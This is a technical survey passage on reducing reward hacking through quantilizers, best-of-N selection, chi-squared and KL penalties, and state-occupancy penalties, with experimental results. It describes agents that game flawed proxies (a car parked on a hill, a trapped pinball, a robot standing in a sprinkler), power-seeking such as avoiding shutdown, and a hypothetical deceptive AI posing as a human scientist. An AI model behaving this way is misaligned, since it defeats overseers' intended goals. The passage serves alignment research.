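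*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out what happens when the premises change. The most worrying change is to let the hidden part of the reward be positive or negative without limit. Suppose half of the base model's outputs are 1,000 points better than the proxy indicates and the other half are 1,000 points worse. The errors average to zero, so the base model looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the bad half. In that setting, only the base model itself has any guarantee.

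This is a serious limitation for agents that act in the world. Ordinary actions can have large good or bad effects, and a quantilizer may keep the harm while discarding the benefits that used to offset it. MIRI lists such cases among those where quantilizers do badly. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey argues that fully general, autonomous tasks belong in this category, and that it is still unclear whether narrower useful tasks satisfy Taylor's premises.

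If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, quantilizing is again the wrong choice. In the worst case, the benefits all lie among low-scoring outputs that the quantilizer never produces, so it suffers the full loss on everything it does produce. A maximizer suffers the same loss but gets the highest proxy reward. Imitating the base model is also reasonable, because it keeps the hidden benefits. Either maximizing or imitating can have the better guarantee, depending on the numbers.

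A policy also loses the guarantee if it ever produces an output the base model never does, since the average cost under the base model gives no information about such outputs. A policy that always picks the same output has nearly the same problem. Carey's post makes this point about agents that maximize reward minus a surprisal penalty. If the action such an agent picks is rare under the base distribution, the ratio of the agent's probability to the base probability is enormous. If actions are continuous, each has a base probability of zero and the possible loss is unlimited.

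The theorem also assumes that designers don't know which outputs are harmful. If they know that the proxy's errors are concentrated among the very highest-scoring outputs, they can do better by discarding those too.

### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks. Each had a deliberately flawed proxy reward and a set of human demonstrations.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations |
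|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far to the right the car is | Minus the time it takes to finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Distance covered plus time before falling | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy. The reinforcement learning agents all exploited the proxy. One parked its car on the right-hand hill, another leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

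The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, so the abstract's statement that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong. The results also don't follow the theory closely, since the best ones were in Hopper and only Video Pinball satisfies the theorem's premises.

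A shortage of data may be part of the problem. The best 1% of the pinball demonstrations is about four games, too few to train a network on. The theorem applies to exact sampling from the top fraction, which a network trained on so few games only approximates.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment on a small grid. One to four tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent observed about the same reward but earned a much higher true reward, with much more variation between runs. One would expect this from a random choice among high-scoring tiles, which picks a good tile 80% of the time when there are four good tiles and one faulty one. The best setting for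 the quantilizing agent changed with the number of good tiles, which an agent wouldn't normally know.

### Objections

The ceiling of 1/q applies to one choice. If a policy quantilizes each step of a long task separately, the ceilings multiply, and over n steps some sequences can become (1/q)^n times as likely. For example, quantilizing each token of a 200-token passage with q = 0.5 can make some passages about 10^60 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

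Designers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole outputs or whole plans, but a single ceiling must cover the entire task. If a ceiling of 100 is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token can become only 2.3% more likely. Quantilizing each choice separately is still safe if the choices are independent and their harms add up, because the total harm also rises at most 1/q-fold. Those assumptions are probably fair for conversations with different users, but less plausible for the steps of one plan, since individually harmless steps can do damage in combination.

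Another objection is that quantilizing with a small q amounts to an unrestricted search over a few bits, about ten for q = 1/1,000. Suppose an ordinary maximizer can choose any strategy with a description of at most n bits, and the base distribution gives higher probability to strategies with shorter descriptions. Each n-bit strategy then has a base probability of very roughly 2^(−n), so a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) scores about as well as the best of them. Conversely, a maximizer could generate a long pseudorandom list of strategies from the base distribution and choose one by its position. One of the first 2^n or so is likely to be in the top 2^(−n) of the distribution, and specifying its position takes about n bits, so the maximizer can score about as well as the quantilizer.

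However, the equivalence covers only performance on the stated goal. The two can get equal scores with very different hidden costs, because the maximizer may pick the same strange strategy every time, whereas the quantilizer's ceiling limits how often it picks each strategy. The objection is more persuasive when q is very small, or when some short description leads to disaster, such as "build a maximizer and let it decide". MIRI responds that a quantilizer avoids delegating in this way if delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. More precisely, it delegates at most 1/q times as often as sampling from the base distribution would.

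Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers using a generative model trained on human behaviour as the base distribution, and concludes that quantilizing adds little to it. Sampling once gives what a fairly good person might do. Selecting the best of many samples gives more capable behaviour, but moves further from the behaviour that made the model seem trustworthy. The rarer samples might include a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human scientist. The number of samples needed also grows quickly, from about 1,000 for ten bits of selection to about a million for twenty.

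One commenter replied that nobody intended quantilizers to make generative models safer. The relevant comparison is with systems that optimize without a base distribution, in cases where the base distribution is safe and mild selection is enough. To avoid drawing many samples for each output, developers could train a second model on the selected samples so that it produces similar outputs in one try. Jermyn's point about capability is harder to answer. The ceiling on expected harm rises in proportion to 1/q, so a quantilizer can't reliably do a task that a trusted model would complete once in a billion attempts and still keep that ceiling low enough to be useful.

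Quantilizers can also tend to seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that an agent can tend to seek power, by which they mean staying alive and keeping its options open, without being a perfect maximizer. In their simplified game of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For every assignment of utilities that makes death the best outcome, swapping the utilities gives two others that make survival best. Any decision procedure whose choices change to match these swaps will therefore choose to survive under most assignments.

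Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes quantilizers in this analysis, with a base distribution that makes all outcomes equally likely. If 990 of 1,000 possible outcomes require an agent to avoid being switched off, choosing at random leads to one of those outcomes 99% of the time, and quantilizing doesn't change that average. But if power-seeking occurs in only one in ten thousand decisions under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 seeks power in at most one in a hundred, whatever its utility function. The result is a reason to choose the base distribution carefully, but only a weak argument against the ceiling.

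### Best-of-N

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build. The closest method in common use is best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs.

Best-of-N has its own ceiling. An output can win only if it is among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times its base probability. So nothing becomes more than N times as likely, and the expected hidden cost rises at most N-fold. Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than y. If the same output rarely turns up twice, the probability ratio is

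π_N(y) / π₀(y) = N u^(N−1)

This ratio rises smoothly with rank, whereas a quantilizer's jumps from zero to 1/q. The two are compared here at the same ceiling.

| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Ratio at the 95th percentile | 10 | 6.3 |
| Ratio at the median | 0 | 0.02 |
| Outputs from the top tenth | 100% | 65% |
| Average percentile | 95 | 91 |
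| KL divergence | 2.30 nats | 1.40 nats |

The quantilizer selects higher-scoring outputs than best-of-N for a given ceiling, which follows from the optimality theorem, but best-of-N does better for a given KL divergence. A quantilizer limited to 1.40 nats would need q = 0.25, and its outputs would average only the 88th percentile.

The KL divergence of best-of-N follows from the formula for the ratio. Its logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N over the selected outputs, so the divergence is

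log N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers give as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two outputs, both equally likely, the most best-of-N can do is always choose the higher-scoring one. That is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at N = 1,000. The formula is accurate when even the most likely output is very improbable, because the gap is at most 2N(N − 1) times that output's probability. This is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers. The bound is still only 10 nats at N = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used.

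Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that best-of-N, like a quantilizer, uses only the ranking of the rewards. Best-of-N is nearly the same as the tilted policy for a KL penalty of weight 1/(N − 1), with log u as the reward, where u is an output's reward quantile among the base model's outputs. This reward strongly discourages low-ranking outputs but barely distinguishes among high-ranking ones. Going from the 1st percentile to the 50th adds 3.9 to it, while going from the 99th to the very top adds 0.01. They conjecture that this makes best-of-N harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.

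Their paper describes training a model to imitate best-of-N, which avoids drawing N outputs for each response. Training runs in rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. Since best-of-N applied M times equals best-of-N^M, ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Each round can at most double an output's probability, but ten rounds can raise it to as much as 1,024 times its probability under the original base model. Resetting the reference model for a KL penalty has a similar effect.

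### Exploitation as N grows

Best-of-N is more likely to draw a rare exploit as N grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that selection can't go beyond what the base model produces, so the danger depends on N and on the exploit's probability p under the base model. The chance of drawing the exploit at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an exploit that occurs once in ten thousand outputs, this is 1% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 10,000. If the exploit has the highest score, best-of-N selects it whenever it is drawn.

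Exploits are a problem even for small N if the base model already produces them often. In a worked example from the same paper, one proxy overrates an output that is easy to reach from the base distribution. Both best-of-N and a KL-penalized policy then become worse than the base model without improving first.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves, as its main theorem, that the curve of true reward against N either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. As N grows, true reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The third is the familiar pattern of overoptimization.

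The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an output is worth 1 point if its proxy score is between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-N then rises to 0.73 at about N = 26, falls to 0.30 at about N = 250, and climbs to 0.99 by N = 5,000. The conclusion holds if true reward, as a function of proxy rank, has at most one turning point. This is plausible for many reward models, but developers would have to check it.

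Khalaf and colleagues study two gentler versions of best-of-N:

- Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). At λ = 0 it is the base model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Its ceiling is also N.
- Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson-distributed number, and keeps the best. If the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, it matches the tilted policy very closely. At the same average reward, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher.

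HedgeTune is a procedure for choosing how strongly to select. It uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the selection strength at which a slight increase no longer changes the average true reward. For soft best-of-N, this is the value of λ at which proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. While the correlation is positive, increasing λ still raises the average true reward.

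One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft best-of-N earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards. A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Its proxies were small reward models, with 44 million parameters, trained on preferences generated by a larger reward model that served as the true reward. Where true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, tuning found the setting that maximized it. With some proxies, any selection lowered true reward, so the best setting was the base model.

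The main obstacle to using this is that it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. But both are proxies too, so the tuning protects only against errors they don't share with the cheaper reward model. Combining several reward models has the same weakness, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that such ensembles reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

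Huang and colleagues found best-of-N suboptimal for expected true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend it using win rate instead, meaning how often the selected output is truly better than a random output from the base model. If the proxy ranks most pairs of base-model outputs correctly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method by this measure, but too large an N still leads to exploitation.

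Their remedy makes best-of-N more like a quantilizer by penalizing any probability the policy gives an output beyond M times the base model's. This penalty is zero for a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They prove that, with suitable tuning, performance no longer declines as N grows. Extra draws then show more accurately which outputs belong in the top fraction, without concentrating the choice on the highest-scoring one.

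### A test on robot models

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested best-of-N on a model that controlled a simulated robot arm in 60 tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate without touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each one, scored it for safety and progress, and selected the best. The researchers then planted errors in this simulator, either adding noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or making its version of the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

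| | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best-of-75, flawed simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Averaged over all tasks and errors, selection still helped slightly with the flawed simulator, although most of the safety benefit disappeared. In some groups of tasks, however, raising N clearly made results worse. In the hardest group of tasks involving human safety, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. Success at handing over a soda can, with noisy positions, fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. These cases show that reversals can happen, but not how common they are, because Khattar and colleagues picked them for their strong effect and ran each task only ten times per setting.

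Selecting only among movements that the noisy simulator predicted to be safe didn't solve the problem. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. More candidates meant more chances to find a movement that the simulator wrongly predicted to be both safe and effective, and a filter that relies on the same predictions can't catch those movements.

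At N = 75, the best settings for soft best-of-N modestly raised safe completion, from 48.7% to 53.0% for the under-responsive arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the over-responsive arm, and reduced violations for both. With noisy positions, the improvement was only about one percentage point. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

The ceiling of N gives almost no protection in this setting, because the robot selects up to 40 times per episode. Some sequences of movements can therefore become up to 75^40, or about 10^75, times as likely as under the original model.

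## Chi-squared penalties and closeness in visited states

A chi-squared penalty charges a policy for the average probability ratio of its outputs, whereas a KL penalty charges for the average logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) [π(y) / π₀(y)] − 1

In the toy model, always writing "a small goblin" multiplies the phrase's probability by 12.3, which gives a chi-squared divergence of 11.3 and a KL divergence of 2.51 nats. Always writing "one little goblin" gives a chi-squared divergence of 999 and a KL divergence of 6.91 nats. The second phrase is 81 times rarer under the base model, which makes the chi-squared divergence about 88 times as large but the KL divergence less than three times as large.

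Chi-squared is a compromise between KL divergence and a fixed ceiling on every ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each output it keeps 100 times as likely, so its average ratio is also 100 and its KL divergence is 4.6 nats. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one in a million base-model outputs. The table shows how common another policy could make it while matching the quantilizer on only one of these measures.

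| Limit on the policy | Largest possible share of outputs |
|---|---|
| No ratio above 100 | 0.01% |
| Average ratio of at most 100 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |

The middle row follows from a general rule. If a policy's average ratio is C and the base model shows a behaviour with probability p, the policy shows it with probability at most √(Cp).

### A linear optimum

With a penalty weight of β/2, training maximizes E[r(y)] − (β/2) χ²(π ‖ π₀). The best policy is

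π(y) = π₀(y) max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy keeps adding probability to an output until the extra charge cancels the extra reward. Under chi-squared that extra charge grows in proportion to the ratio, so the ratio rises linearly with reward. Under KL it grows only with the ratio's logarithm, so the ratio rises exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 lets no output become more than 11 times as likely. The KL limit at the same β is about 22,000.

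In the earlier example, a proxy overrates one output by 100 points, and the base model produces that output once in ten thousand samples. For a fair comparison, each penalty's β is set so that one point of real improvement doubles an output's odds. With KL, that β is 1.44, and the bad output makes up virtually all of the trained model's samples. With chi-squared, it is about 1, and the bad output makes up 1% of samples. Even at 1%, the average loss is one point, as much as the improvement is worth.

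The size of the error still matters under a chi-squared penalty, unlike with a quantilizer. If the proxy overrated the same output by 10,000 points, the chi-squared policy would produce only that output.

A chi-squared penalty also limits gains in proxy reward for many heavy-tailed rewards where a KL penalty doesn't. A policy can't raise its average proxy reward by more than σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. When the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, σ is 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 gains at most 0.09 points. This protection disappears if the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite.

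### How reward errors carry over

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a statistical reason for using this divergence. Developers can measure a reward model's error on the base model's outputs, but they need to know its error on the new policy's outputs. Let e(y) be the error on an output and w(y) its probability ratio. Then

E_π[|e|] = E₀[w |e|] ≤ √(E₀[w²] E₀[e²]) = √(C E₀[e²])

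where E_π averages over the policy's outputs and E₀ over the base model's. C is the policy's average ratio, or 1 + χ². Researchers call it the coverage coefficient, and a low value means that the base model often produces the kind of output the policy favours. The average error on the new policy's outputs is therefore at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the base model's.

For the output overrated by 100 points, the mean squared error under the base model is 1. A policy with C = 4 therefore has an average error of at most 2 points. A policy that always gives the bad output has C = 10,000 and an average error of 100, which equals the bound. KL divergence gives no bound of this kind, because a policy can have a very small KL divergence and a very large coverage coefficient.

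A chi-squared penalty allows for this error. If ε is the root-mean-square error, ε√C is at most βC + ε²/(4β) for any positive β, so a penalty of βC accounts for all of the possible error except ε²/(4β). With a well-chosen β, the trained policy falls short of any other policy by at most roughly ε√C*, where C* is the other policy's coverage coefficient. Training can therefore compete with any policy that the base model covers well, even if other policies are badly covered. With a KL penalty, the guarantee generally depends on the worst-covered policy that training might reach.

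Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers. The base model gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), and a poor answer otherwise, where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other two answers are worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the reward model may credit the wrong one.

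Suppose it does, and n is 10,000. A KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer 1% of the time at β = 0.11 and 47% of the time at half that weight. Under a chi-squared penalty, the rate is below 0.1% at both weights. A carefully chosen KL weight works well enough here, but the paper also includes a harder example in which no KL weight does.

### Training on preferences with chi-squared

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm, relies on the formula for the tilted policy, in which an output's reward equals β log w plus a constant. Huang and colleagues replace log w with w + log w and call the result χPO. The w term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the log w term comes from an added KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the policy still determines every output's reward.

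The experiment compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

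The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. In the other rows, χPO performs much better than DPO when training is long or β is small. But at the same β, χPO has DPO's KL penalty plus a chi-squared penalty, so it is bound to stay closer to the base model. The experiment doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β would have performed as well over four passes.

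The guarantee also assumes that each answer has a single underlying score and that the difference between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer one over the other. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no algorithm can always compete with even the well-covered policies.

### Coverage and best-of-N

The same measure explains why best-of-N fails as N grows. If outputs rarely repeat, best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2 for large N, so its average reward error can grow with √N.

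Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin with a limit on every method that samples from a base model and scores the samples with an imperfect reward model. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, they construct a case in which some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C does better by at least

¼ ε √C

where ε is again the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, this is 0.125 points, and no amount of additional sampling removes it.

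Best-of-N falls further short. With logarithms and constants left out and rewards between 0 and 1, its loss relative to a policy with coverage coefficient C is at most about

C/N + ε√N

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough output, and the second is the loss from selecting for the reward model's errors. The proof that a large N does harm relies on constructed cases where this loss actually occurs. In these cases, the reward model overrates outputs that the base model rarely produces, and a large N makes drawing one likely.

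Since N controls both terms, developers can't reduce one without increasing the other. The best choice of N gives a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), and in some cases best-of-N can't improve on that rate. For ε = 0.001, the loss is about 0.01, while the theoretical limit is about 0.001. Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if both the average ratio and the largest ratio are small for the policy it competes with.

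The paper's alternative, called inference-time pessimism, samples from the chi-squared optimum without training a model:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max{0, (r − λ)/β} averages one over these outputs.
3. Draw new outputs one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to max{0, (r − λ)/β}, scaled so that an output with the highest possible reward is always accepted.
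4. Return the first accepted output, or an unfiltered sample if none of N draws is accepted.

Here β sets how strongly the method selects, and N only has to be large enough for the sampling to be accurate. With the right β, the loss is within a constant factor of the theoretical limit, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The right β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

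The linear optimum is also easy to sample from. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling needs at most about 11 draws on average per accepted output, whereas it can need thousands for the KL optimum.

### Results on mathematics and science questions

The experiments used GSM8K, the harder problems in MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters scored answers from several base models. With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's kept rising and then levelled off.

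The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to one base model, Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N drew 8,192 answers per question.

| Task and method | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chi-squared | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, chi-squared | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
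| MATH, chi-squared | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The clearest improvement is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model. Best-of-N is slightly ahead in four of the twelve comparisons, three of them with the Llama reward model. Many of the differences in either direction are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers chose its best β but not the best N for best-of-N.

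Huang and colleagues suggest that the advantage doesn't show on these tasks because each answer is either right or wrong. The ideal policy then samples only correct answers, in the base model's proportions, so every answer it gives has the same ratio. Its largest ratio therefore equals its average, which makes best-of-N nearly optimal in theory. They expect a larger difference when graders also assess the quality of the reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

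### Correlated proxies

These results treat each answer as a single choice. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that act over many steps, starting from their definition of a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. To make this exact, they use the occupancy measure, the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}]

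The sum runs over time steps t. The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the policy is in that state and takes that action, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ < 1 gives later steps less weight. A policy's normalized return is its average reward under its occupancy measure. A proxy has correlation ρ > 0 if its rewards and the true rewards have that correlation over states and actions drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure.

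Under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was a rescaled version of the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the newer definition and describes it as less strict.

Let G be a policy's gain in true return over the base policy and G̃ its gain in proxy return, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The main theorem is

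G ≥ (1/ρ) [G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. For the proof, write the standardized proxy as ρ times the standardized true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − ρ². Changing the policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), by the inequality that Huang, Zhan and colleagues use for reward errors. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

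For example, with ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the proxy return can rise by at most one standard deviation. A rise of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40, but a rise of 0.4 does not guarantee any gain. If ρ = 0.5 instead, the proxy return must rise by more than 0.87 before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy return minus σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. If this quantity rises above its value for the base policy, the true return has risen too. However, for any correlation below one, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which another policy improves both rewards but no policy raises the quantity above its base value. When no policy does, the safe choice is to keep the base policy.

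Developers also have to estimate ρ without observing the true reward everywhere. A learned reward whose mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance has a correlation of at least 0.9 with it, so a modest set of reliable labels on samples from the base policy might be enough for the estimate. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) handles the uncertainty differently, by training the policy against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

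### Matching actions and matching states

A policy can take nearly the same actions as the base policy in every state and still end up in very different states. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks, a controller gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes low insulin costs. A controller that slightly reduces each dose acts much like the base controller at any given moment, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

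A simplified version shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the base controller's doses vary randomly with a standard deviation of one unit, the new controller gives 0.1 units less on average, and shortfalls accumulate without correction. Each dose adds 0.005 nats of KL divergence. After 1,000 doses, the total shortfall averages 100 units, while the base controller's total has a standard deviation of about 32. The two distributions of total insulin have a KL divergence of 5 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000.

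Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any such penalty, they construct an environment with a horizon long enough that the penalty fails. At each step, the base policy has a small chance of moving permanently from a good state to a bad one with higher proxy reward. Doubling that chance hardly changes the policy's action probabilities, but over a long episode the policy spends much more time in the bad state. The gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, and the true return falls.

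Penalizing a change in visited states is harder in practice, because nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They estimate the probability ratio from its output and use that ratio to adjust the reward. They alternate between training the discriminator and the policy. Large ratios make this unstable, and training crashed without a cap on the adjustment.

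### Experiments on five tasks

Besides the insulin task, the experiments covered traffic control, lockdown policy during a simulated pandemic, a small gridworld and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the traffic task, a car that maximizes average speed stops on the on-ramp and blocks the cars behind it, so highway traffic never has to let anyone merge. The proxy reward in the pandemic task leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause. In the gridworld, a robot that should water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

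The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
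| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

The case for comparing visited states is strong. In the glucose task, penalties on actions alone left the policy slightly worse than the base policy, while penalties on states and actions brought it most of the way to −43.4, the score of a policy trained on the true reward. The pandemic results are similar, though every penalized policy remained far below the −2.65 from training on the true reward.

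The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. With penalties on actions alone, KL was slightly ahead in three of the four simulated tasks. With penalties on states alone, KL was ahead in the pandemic and traffic tasks, although its traffic runs varied enormously. Chi-squared had its largest advantage in the gridworld, but the table understates KL's performance there. In the paper's full results, KL on states reached 7.62 at one penalty weight, still well below chi-squared's 9.07.

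The RLHF experiment used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters as the base policy, a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy, and one with 8 billion as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty instead raised it to 16.81 ± 0.27, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 ± 0.07, where the ranges are standard deviations across runs. Using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of divergence, since the gap of 0.13 between the two is less than half the standard deviation of the KL runs and under 2% of what the policy lost without a penalty.

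However, chi-squared was more reliable. It beat the base policy at five of the nine weights tried, which spanned a hundredfold range, while KL beat it at only two neighbouring weights. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs had a similar median, but one of the five exploited the reward and won only 12%. This reliability matters because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best weights, which developers usually can't do.

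Some of the difference may come from the implementation. Laidlaw and colleagues added both penalties to the loss instead of subtracting them from the reward. For KL, this is the biased version that GRPO also uses, and its gradient mainly keeps the base model's usual outputs from becoming rare. The chi-squared version still directly discourages large ratios.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less favourable results for penalties on visited states. In several gridworlds, it compares a safe starting policy, a policy that exploits the proxy and a good policy trained on the true reward. It checks each of ten runs for a penalty weight that would rank the good policy above the other two, and in many cases there is none. Suppose the good policy gains 1 point of proxy reward over the safe policy at a divergence of 4, and the exploiting policy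 gains 3 points at a divergence of 5. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 0.25, and beats the exploiting one only if it is above 2. When good behaviour is nearly as unfamiliar as the exploit and earns less proxy reward, a distance penalty can't rule out the exploit without also ruling out the good behaviour.

### Long outputs and language-model agents

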